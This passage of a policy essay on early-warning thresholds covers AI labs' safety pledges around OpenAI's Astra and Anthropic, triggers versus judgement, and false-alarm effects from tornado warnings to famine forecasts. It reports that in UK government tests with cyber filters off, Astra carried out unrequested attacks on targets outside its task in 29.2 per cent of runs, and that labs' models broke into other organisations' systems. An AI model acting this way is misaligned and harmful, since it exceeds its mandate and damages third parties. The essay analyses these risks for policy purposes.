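Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. A margin should lead to early action like this, because waiting for proof would have used up the time for preparation.

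The Critical rating barely delayed Astra's release, but it changed what most customers could do with the model. On 3 September OpenAI began to offer Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

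Whether that response was adequate depends on how well the restrictions work. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The tests show why Astra needs restrictions, but they don't measure how often someone could get round them.

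Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that under its revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous technology from less careful developers. But the pledge now gives the least protection in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If every company makes its caution depend on the others, none may stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

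Both companies have since paused some work, although no threshold required it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in riskier training. These decisions show that companies can stop when they choose to. But the decisions came after the companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems, and an early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before such break-ins happen.

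### Automatic triggers or judgement

Sarma and colleagues caution against treating AI indicators as trip wires that set off fixed responses. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means once a model crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on tests whose designers expected them to last for years, but no single result has changed policy dramatically.

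One of their examples shows the difficulty. They suggest people should reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of merged code that Claude writes (over 80 per cent) would meet this threshold, but the share of research it leads (26 per cent) would not.

The best argument for commitments made in advance is that discretion has often led to delay, as it did in 2011, when donors had full discretion and almost a year of warnings. Past AI milestones changed little, but that may be only because nobody had agreed what to do about them, which could also support firmer triggers. A public commitment also gives other people time to prepare and lets them check whether the company or government kept it.

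These positions are closer than they seem, because Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment. Such a trigger commits people to reviewing the evidence again, but not to a particular action. The danger is that the review ends without a decision. This would be less likely if the rules named who must decide, set a deadline and specified what happens if no decision is made by then. For an AI company, the default might be to keep a new model off the market until the review is complete.

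The choice should also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Sending $53 to a family that turns out not to need it does little harm, so an automatic payment is sensible. Stopping a large training run is expensive, and the tests behind the decision are imprecise, so there is more reason to involve people. But if continuing the run could cause irreversible harm, those people need to decide before the evidence is conclusive.

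Sarma and colleagues also propose matching the timing of a response to the type of harm. They want a model's capabilities in pre-release tests to trigger security measures, because a model that could help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need years to set up the programmes to deliver it.

### When action hides the event

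When officials respond to an alarm and prevent a crisis, the alarm looks false. Suppose an indicator gives 20 alarms, ten of which would be followed by a crisis if nobody acted, and misses two other crises. Without any action, half of its alarms would be correct and its hit rate would be 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent. If officials act on every alarm and prevent five of the ten crises, only a quarter of the alarms appear correct and the hit rate falls to 5 out of 7, or 71 per cent, even though the indicator is as good as before.

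Drehmann and Tsatsaronis expect the link between the credit gap and crises to weaken if capital buffers work, and they would regard that as a sign of success, not a reason to drop the indicator. That is fair, but the link could also weaken because the gap had stopped working as a warning, and defenders of a bad indicator could claim that every false alarm was a crisis averted.

In September 2022, for example, food-security analysts projected famine in two districts of Somalia before the end of the year. Aid increased and nobody declared a famine, so a simple score would count the projection as a false alarm. Yet a study released by UNICEF and the World Health Organization in 2023 estimated that the drought had caused 43,000 extra deaths in 2022. The analysts had been right about the danger, and the aid probably kept it from getting worse.

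Researchers can separate these explanations better if officials record what they did after each alarm and when. An automatic rule also helps, because it treats cases close to the threshold differently depending on which side they fall, even though they are otherwise much alike. If a 50 per cent forecast chance of flooding triggers a payment and a 49 per cent chance does not, comparing many districts just above and just below the threshold gives a fair estimate of the payment's effect. Banking crises are too rare for this method, and officials who depart from the guide make the comparison harder.

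AI models allow another approach, because researchers can switch off the safeguards and test the same model in a simulation. The British tests of Astra did this and gave evidence that the danger was real without anyone suffering an attack. A company that withholds a model could let outsiders run similar tests, which would help show whether its alarm was justified. The simulation still has to resemble the conditions the model would meet in use.

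### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Officials often worry that people will ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Tornado warnings provide much of the evidence, since roughly three quarters of American ones are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more in areas where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher.

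Survey results are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false warnings were less likely to take shelter. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. Their respondents also had little idea how often local warnings were false. Answers about past behaviour are less reliable than records of deaths and injuries, but a county's death toll also depends on factors such as housing quality, which are hard to allow for fully.

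Professionals who see an alarm every day may learn its error rate better than the public does. In laboratory experiments, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*). If a quarter of the alarms were real, they typically responded to about a quarter. This is a bad strategy when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because people who respond to only a quarter of alarms would ignore most of the real emergencies.

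Reducing false alarms is one remedy, but it usually means missing more events. Another is to tell people how likely the event is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this in an experiment where participants decided whether to salt icy roads. They trusted the advice less when it produced more false alarms, though a small reduction in false alarms made little difference. Giving them the probability of freezing temperatures improved both their trust and their decisions.
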